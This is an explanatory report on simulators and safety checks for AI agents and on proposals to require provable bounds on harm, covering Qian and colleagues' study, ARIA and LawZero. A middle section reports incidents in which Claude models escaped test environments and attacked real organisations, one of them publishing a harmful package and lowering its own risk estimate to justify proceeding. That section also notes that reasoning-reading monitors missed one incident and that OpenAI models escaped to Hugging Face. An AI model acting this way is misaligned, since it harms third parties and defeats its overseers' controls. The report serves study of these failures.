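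Revision can even weaken the check. Suppose every action the agent proposes is harmful, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the agent proposes one action in each of three rounds and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts a harmful action is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. WAC does worse in this case because it acts even when the judge rejects every action.

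Developers could turn the score into an estimate of risk by letting the agent act on copied websites, recording which actions did harm, and calculating the share of harmful actions at each score. WebDreamer's 81% cannot replace this test, because in the other 19% of situations a wrong action scored higher than the correct one, and many wrong actions only lead to an unhelpful page.

### What an error rate would add when buying a ticket

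Suppose an agent has to book a flight. A non-refundable ticket costs $200 and a refundable one costs $230. The simulator predicts that either click will book the right flight, and the judge gives both a score of 1, so the scores give the agent no reason to pay the extra $30.

Suppose tests show that a fraction p of bookings are wrong, for instance because they are for the wrong day, even though the simulator predicted the right one. If a non-refundable booking is wrong, the user has to buy another ticket, so the expected cost is $200 × (1 + p), assuming the second booking is correct. With a refundable ticket, the user gets the money back and still pays $230 in total.

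| Error rate | Expected cost, non-refundable | Expected cost, refundable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $230 |
| 5% | $210 | $230 |
| 15% | $230 | $230 |
| 22% | $244 | $230 |

The refundable ticket is the better choice only if the error rate is above 15%. The agent also has to consider how uncertain the estimate of this rate is. If one of 20 test bookings was wrong, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, so a cautious agent would buy the refundable ticket. If ten of 200 were wrong, the estimate is still 5%, but the upper limit is only about 8%, so the cheaper ticket is reasonable. Both calculations assume that the test bookings resemble the real one.

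A user who can't afford to lose $200 might instead set a risk tolerance, such as a 2% chance of losing the fare. At an error rate of 5%, the rule from the first section forbids the non-refundable ticket, although it is cheaper on average. With the refundable ticket, the user loses the fare only if the booking is wrong and the refund also fails, perhaps because the agent misread the conditions. If 10% of refunds fail and the two errors are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, which is within the tolerance. But if one misread page causes both errors, the risk could be as high as 5%, and the rule would forbid this ticket too.

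The agent can lower the error rate without a better simulator. Choosing a date and entering a passenger's name are usually reversible, so it can do both on the real website and read the summary before it pays. Only the last click then depends on a prediction. The agent can also ask the user to check the summary. At an error rate of 5%, mistakes on a non-refundable booking lose $10 on average, so a check that catches them is worthwhile if it takes less than $10 worth of the user's time.

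## Language-model agents that choose between simulating and acting

The designers of the web agents in the previous section decided in advance when the agents would simulate. A language-model agent could instead have the simulator as an optional tool and decide before each action whether to simulate that action first. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, tests how well agents make this decision. In the tasks that required actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, yet most agents did worse with it than without it.

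### An exact simulator as an optional tool

One of the tasks, FrozenLake, is to guide a figure across ice to a gift without falling into a hole. The agent sees the grid from above. Each turn, it can give up to three moves, such as "down, right, right", and chooses whether to send them to a simulator or to the real game. The simulator returns up to three images of what would happen and leaves the real figure where it is. Both kinds of result go into the same record, which the agent reads before its next turn. An attempt lasts at most 15 turns, including simulated ones.

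In the other three agent tasks, the agent had to find its way through a building, control a robot arm or push boxes onto marked squares. The researchers simulated proposed actions by running them in a copy of the environment's current state, so model error cannot explain the results. FrozenLake may be a partial exception, because its instructions warn that the figure can slide too far. If this is random, the figure may slide differently in the copy. The researchers also used four sets of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator.

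Nine models did each task in three modes. The simulator was hidden from the agent, available as an option, or compulsory before every real action. These are the averages for the four agent tasks:

| Model | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, forced | Attempts with a simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
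| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | almost 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Optional access to the simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models, and six of the nine models did worse with it. Forcing the models to simulate lowered the average success rate in every task. On the image questions, access made almost no difference, and GPT-5 never used the simulator.

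The published rates correspond to 684 attempts per model in each mode. When use of the simulator was optional, GPT-5 succeeded in 64 attempts that it had failed without the simulator and failed in 58 where it had succeeded, so its small gain may be due to chance. Llama-4-Maverick gained 79 successes and lost 134, a net loss that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The simulator did not cause all of these changes, however. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in only one of 300 navigation attempts, but the outcome changed in 93, about equally often for better and for worse. The researchers ran each attempt once per mode, and the longer instructions or small variations between runs were evidently enough to change many results.

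### What the simulations cost

An ideal decision maker can't do worse by having an exact simulator that uses no resources, because it can always ignore the results. The agents that did worse must have used the results badly or spent too many resources getting them.

Each simulation used up one of the 15 turns, leaving fewer for real actions. When forced to simulate, GPT-5-mini averaged 9.7 simulations in 13.3 turns. That left 3.6 turns for real actions, half as many as it took when the simulator was hidden. GPT-5 averaged only 4.4 simulations in 11.3 turns, which left 6.9 for real actions, compared with 7.7 with the simulator hidden, and its success rate fell the least. Qian and colleagues say that the number of turns did not differ meaningfully between modes, but these figures suggest otherwise. A fairer test of forced simulation would limit only the turns used for real actions.

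The turn limit explains less of the results with optional access, where most models simulated far less often.

### Three decisions an agent can get wrong

Qian and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to how agents manage their simulations. They distinguish three decisions:

1. When to simulate, and what. Some agents skip a simulation that would help, while others simulate obvious moves or send the simulator vague requests.
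2. How to read the result. An agent may misinterpret what it sees, or simulate only the option it already prefers. If it asks a video generator to show someone breaking down a locked door, it may get a convincing video of exactly that, even if the real door would hold.
3. How to turn the result into action. Some agents keep revising their plans after each simulation, or repeat the same moves without getting any closer to the goal.

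The third kind of failure was the most common in the agent tasks, and the second in the image questions. The researchers suggest that an agent avoid seeking confirmation by simulating several different options and comparing the results.

The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the success rates. The researchers derived their categories by examining 60 cases by hand. GPT-4o then labelled all the cases by comparing what the agent did with and without the simulator, and it chose the same main cause as the researchers in 49 of the original 60. But many outcomes changed without any simulation, so GPT-4o may sometimes have found a cause for a difference that had nothing to do with the simulator.

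The instructions may also have discouraged the agents from using the simulator, because they described its output as "predictive, not authoritative", although in the agent tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. An agent without an error bound can't tell whether to trust the simulator over its own judgement, so some of the reluctance may have been sensible caution. The study includes no model newer than 2025 and leaves out Claude and Gemini because of their cost, so current agents may do better.

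### When a simulation is worth its cost

Suppose an agent will carry out an action unless a simulation changes its mind. Simulating first is worthwhile on average if

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · F.

Here p is the probability that the action would do harm, L is the loss if it does, and d is the probability that the simulation makes the agent drop a harmful action. The loss from simulating is c, the probability that the simulation makes the agent drop a harmless action is f, and the loss from dropping that action is F.

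For example, an agent tidying a company's files wants to delete a folder. There is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong one, and deleting the wrong folder would cost $500. A simulation costs $0.10 and would stop 90% of wrong deletions. It would also stop 5% of correct ones, each of which would take up $2 of an employee's time. The simulation saves $9 on average and costs about $0.20 in total, so the agent should run it. If the agent only wants to open the folder, a mistake wastes perhaps $0.05 of computing time, and the simulation would save less than a tenth of a cent.

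Looking further ahead raises c, while d and f depend on the agent as well as the simulator. Even an exact simulator can make an agent worse, because an agent that ignores warnings has a low d and one that keeps abandoning good plans has a high f.

An agent that is wrongly sure of its action will estimate p as near zero and skip the simulation. Designers should therefore require a simulation wherever L is large, as with the web agents' purchases. The forced mode was much cruder because it also required simulation before harmless moves.

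In FrozenLake, a single step into a hole ends the attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 77% of attempts with the simulator hidden, 89% when it was optional and 91% when it was compulsory. This is weak evidence that a mandatory check can help a capable agent when mistakes are final. Each figure comes from only 64 attempts, and seven of the other eight models did worse when forced to use the simulator.

### Training agents to simulate selectively

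According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the central open challenges for agents that simulate tool calls before making them are deciding when to simulate and how to use the result. Qian and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can teach agents to make these decisions, and propose training them with rewards for useful simulations and penalties for excessive ones.

Two later studies report progress with training. *WM-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that operate graphical interfaces and can call a simulator. Early in training, the agents made about four calls per task, many of them to check obvious actions. By the end, they made about 1.8, mostly when they were unsure or when a mistake would have spoiled the rest of the task, and they earned higher rewards. The higher rewards may come from learning the tasks rather than from using the simulator better,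 since agents that had learned the tasks would also need the simulator less.

The model in *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) learned to simulate mainly when a problem involved complicated movement or spatial relations. It called its simulator in 42.5% of cases, usually only once. In the examples shown, it followed a rollout that corrected its reasoning and rejected misleading ones. It was less accurate when it made several calls, because those cases were harder. Qian and colleagues also found that success was less common when there were more calls, and interpreted this as a sign of confusion. Harder tasks may also explain some of that pattern.

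An agent can choose well when to simulate and still have an inaccurate learned simulator. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested agents that used a language model to simulate a game with several players. When the simulator had no information about what the other players would do, considering more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual one, as we would expect from the optimizer's curse. The advice to simulate several options therefore works best when the simulator is as good as the copies in the agent tasks. Attackers can also manipulate a learned simulator into predicting that a harmful action is harmless (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, *False Prophets*, 2026).

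### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose between the simulator and the real environment, and the software sent each action to the one the agent chose. If an action that the agent believes is a test reaches the real environment instead, it can do real harm.

This happened in several security tests run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. They were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but were given no limits on where they could search. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the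 partner that built the tests, they did have internet access.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, whereas the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open.

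The three incidents took place in six runs and involved three models, which understood their situation differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued the attack and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
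- An internal research model broke into one company's application while assuming that everything it could reach was simulated. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had wrong information about where they were. On 9 September, Anthropic revised this assessment and reported a fourth incident, from January. It acknowledged that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that they were based only on the models' written reasoning.

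Further tests had shown that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. It abandoned the plan in every replay only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish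 the package in 22% of replays.

Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed, almost without checking, that it was allowed to attack. The internal model had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. That model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays. These findings depend heavily on other language models to classify what Claude wrote, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to run its own investigation.

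An agent that isn't sure whether it is in a simulation could apply the rule from the first section. If an action would almost certainly cause harm in a real setting, the probability of harm is about equal to the probability that the setting is real. In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. With a risk tolerance of 2%, the rule would forbid the action. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less without any new evidence, and the rule would then allow the action. The rule offers no protection if an agent can change the probability to suit its plan.

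Telling a model that its target is real doesn't always stop it either. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes another incident in July, in which Mythos 5 tried and failed to get harmful code into a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's later experiments, it continued even after repeated messages that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. In Anthropic's replays from one point in that run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

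Newer Claude models do better, though not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the earlier incident with the software package, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

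Designers can reduce the risk without determining whether a model has mistaken a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a safety filter for cases where that isolation fails. When the filter detects that a model has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards are easier to mislead. When Anthropic tried such monitors on the original runs, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated.

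## Proposals to require a bound on harm before an AI system acts

Anthropic's filter covers one danger, a model that has unexpectedly gained internet access. Some researchers want a more general safeguard, under which a powerful AI system may not act until someone has shown that the probability of harm is below an agreed limit. The first section's rule, which adds an error bound to the simulated risk, already has this form. But the delivery robot's designers only had to bound errors about floors and staircases, while an AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines could do harm in far more ways.

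### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining an AI with three other parts. A *world model* simulates the effects of the AI's actions (the term here includes hand-written simulators). A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a plan or policy against both and produces a proof that it meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

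One proposed example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and its specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. The laboratory makes a sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk is below a conservative limit. The verifier checks the output, so nobody has to understand how the AI chose the sequence.

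The world model may return a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. This is useful for human behaviour, which is hard to predict. A model of a street could include both "the pedestrian steps out" and "the pedestrian waits" as possibilities without assigning a probability to either, and the verifier would have to check that the plan is safe in both cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

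They rank ways to build each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models, tested against models made by people; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
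| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the impressions of human judges; 2: rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: formal rules for a few properties; 4: formal rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some concepts; 5: formal rules that AI writes and people audit | 6: comprehensive formal rules written by hand; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: improvised or standard tests | 3–5: randomised tests and automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: searches with known coverage after a limited time; 9: a proven bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

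The verifier has to reach at least level 8 to give strong guarantees. Proofs at that level currently take specialists a lot of work, even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a program of a few hundred lines can check its proofs.

### Objections to the model, the specification and the proof

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a provably safe policy stays safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in the first section. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. They point out that every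 approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit.

The first reply is correct, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37%. Treating all human behaviour as possible can also freeze the system, like the robot in the crowd. The argument from dangerous plans seems weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a bound on harm has to cover everything a plan might cause. For example, the program that beat KataGo found a winning strategy although it otherwise played badly.

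Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from a causal definition. An event does harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose doctors score a patient's health from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.7. A drug that leaves the patient at 0.5 does harm if another drug would have led to 0.8, but not if every alternative would also have led to 0.5. Someone still has to choose the default and score every outcome, and a capable planner may find outcomes that score well but nobody wants.

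Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal or specification, and that limited specifications can already be useful. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens would be valuable even if nobody defined harm in general. This is a good argument for narrow guarantees, but with a limited specification, a figure such as "0.1% risk of harm" covers only the listed harms, as in the example of the delivery robot and the glass cabinet.

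Even a perfect proof applies only to the system it describes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs left out. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a simpler backup system if observations contradict the world model. They also suggest authorising the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. These measures help only if an error shows up before it does serious damage.

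### Keeping several theories of the world

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how a verifier could bound harm without knowing which world model is right. Their method uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of many world models, which they call theories, as data come in. It rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

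Suppose an AI system that manages a water supply wants to open a valve, the risk tolerance is 0.01, and there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average risk, weighted by each theory's probability, is 0.0077, so a rule based on the average allows the action. A more cautious rule uses the highest risk predicted by any theory with a probability above 0.05. That is B's prediction of 0.02, so the rule blocks the action. The most cautious rule uses the highest risk predicted by any theory at all, which is 0.5.

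If the probabilities of the theories are right, the average is the best estimate of the risk. But those probabilities depend on limited data and on the *prior*, the probabilities the designers assigned before seeing any data. The real risk is twice the tolerance if B is true and fifty times the tolerance if C is true.

Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different cut-off in their main result. They rank the theories from most to least probable, and call a theory plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 for B, which meets it, and 0.05 for C, which does not. The highest plausible risk is therefore 0.02 again.

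They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest plausible risk, for any action at any time. The proof has two steps:

1. Misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The reasoning is the same as for a fair bet, where a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20.
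2. As long as this doesn't happen, the true theory's probability stays above α. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always qualifies as plausible, and the highest plausible risk is at least as high as the risk it predicts.

The theorem holds even if the data depend on the AI's earlier actions. It assumes the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly.

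Requiring high confidence makes the rule much stricter. If each of the three theories had a prior of 1/3, α = 0.05 would guarantee the bound with just under 85% probability. A 99% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0033, but then C counts as plausible and the bound rises to 0.5. With a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005. The prior of an exactly correct theory of the open world would presumably be much smaller still. The verifier would therefore have to count a huge number of very unlikely theories as plausible, and some of them would probably predict disaster for almost any action.

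Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent data from an unchanging source. After enough data, the true risk is no higher than the risk predicted by the theory whose probability times predicted harm is largest. In the example, that theory is C, so the bound is 0.5. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

### A test with an exploding slot machine

The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average payout is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The agent learns about the list from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 turns, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games.

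With α close to 0, the main rule blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the main rule did about as well as the rule based on the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and at that level the rule would block nearly everything. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, this good overall record came from the less dangerous levers. For levers with a 50% chance of an explosion, the rule usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

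The test therefore supports the objection that a system with a strong guarantee may be too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They also leave open how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities. An agent might learn to exploit these errors by finding actions whose risk the network underestimates.

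For comparison, the experiment included a rule that used the true risk of every action. When this rule allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, the machine still exploded often, because taking 25 actions that each have a 10% risk gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Choosing a risk tolerance

A tolerance for single actions means little without the number of actions. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 0.0001 probability of harm. The chance that none does harm is 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. Lower tolerances give:

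| Risk per action | Chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 1.0% |

If the actions are not independent, the chance of any harm can be very different. Suppose the only danger is one particular error in the world model, which has a probability of 0.0001 and would make every action harmful. The chance of any harm is then only 0.01%, but if the error is present, all 10,000 actions will be harmful. This matters for AI systems that run as many identical copies, because the copies share the same errors.

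It is therefore safer to set a risk limit for the whole deployment and divide it among the actions, equally or unequally. With a total of 1%, an operator could allow a risk of 0.09% for each of ten important actions and 0.00001% for each of 9,990 routine ones.

Risks that people accept in other industries can help to set the total risk to allow. The bridge failure rate of 0.4% per decade is about one in 2,500 per year. For self-driving cars, the Mobileye researchers suggested a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. An AI system that takes one risky action per minute would meet this target only if the risk per action were at most one in 60 billion. Testing for such a low risk would be as impractical as it is for cars, which is one reason to want proofs.

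Such comparisons work only for harms of similar size. A bridge collapse affects the people on or near the bridge, while a failure of a widely used AI system could affect millions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention *societal risk curves*, which set an acceptable yearly frequency for each size of harm. A curve might allow one $1 million accident per year and one $1 billion accident per thousand years. Both average $1 million in losses per year, but many people would want the larger accident to be rarer than that.

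The tolerance should also depend on the consequences of refusing an action. If refusing loses $50 and the harm would cost $1 million, acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability of harm is below 50/1,000,000 = 0.00005. For an irreparable disaster, the acceptable risk would be far lower. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example when it delays a patient's treatment or shuts down the controller of a moving car. In such cases, the verifier should compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing.

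These choices determine who bears the risk, so engineers can't settle them by calculation alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the limits through collective deliberation. An explicit specification makes this easier, because regulators and the public can read it and object to it.

### How ARIA changed its programme

Dalrymple tried to put the proposal into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

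ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of this plan and moved that part's £18 million to building tools for general AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that these models were improving so quickly that it made more sense to build better tools for them than to train specialised models. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

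In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is funding an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while a small team of people directs and audits them. Agents could store a theorem in the planned database only with a valid proof. ARIA also wants to study how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks.

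Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can specify much more precisely what a program must never do than they can define harm. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the work needed for such proofs has historically grown quickly with system size. The plan depends on AI to change this, and Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question.

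Another objection to gatekeepers is that developers who adopt them may lose business to competitors who don't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that specifications and verification tools are a large but one-time expense, after which checking each new system could be fairly cheap. ARIA's toolkit could test this claim, but developers would still be free not to adopt gatekeepers.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

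Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop a predictor that could serve as such a gatekeeper. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports its launch on 3 June 2025. LawZero calls its design Scientist AI because the system should explain and predict the world with no goal of changing it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the argument that this design would be safe. Two features are meant to keep the predictor from developing goals of its own:

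- Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor can then learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, without imitating their aims.
- Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A predictor that manipulated people would gain nothing in training from doing so.

A separate program uses the predictor to estimate the harm from each proposed answer or action, and blocks those that are too risky. It compares the *odds* of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) with the odds if the system gives no answer. If the program allows the odds to double, it would permit an answer that raises the risk from 10% to 18%, but block one that raises it from one in a billion to three in a billion. Designers would therefore also need an absolute limit if the risk of doing nothing is already high.

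The predictor is also less cautious than the 2024 method because it is designed to report the average over all theories. In the valve example, it would report 0.0077, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow the action even though theory B predicts twice that risk.

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause serious harm despite the check:

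probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

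Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and few predictors would repeatedly underestimate danger in a coordinated way by accident. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences. A critic could object that training might still produce a hidden goal by accident. They reply that such a predictor would have to show its goal in its explanations or keep making coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises, but they acknowledge that some of its internal beliefs might never appear in words. The bound therefore depends on the sizes of C and R, for which they give arguments but no measurements from a trained system.

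The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It might therefore not cover a single wrong prediction that lets a dangerous DNA sequence through. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the program that labels the training data must achieve, but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

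Competition is a problem for LawZero too. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told The Guardian the predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero started with about $30 million, far too little to train a model on that scale, so it hopes to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading companies still prefer autonomous agents, partly for the prospect of quick profits.

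LawZero has since changed its plans as well. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Bengio says he now expects serious failures sooner. LawZero has therefore turned to shorter-term goals, and first wants to show that a different way of training can produce AI systems that don't secretly cheat on their tasks.
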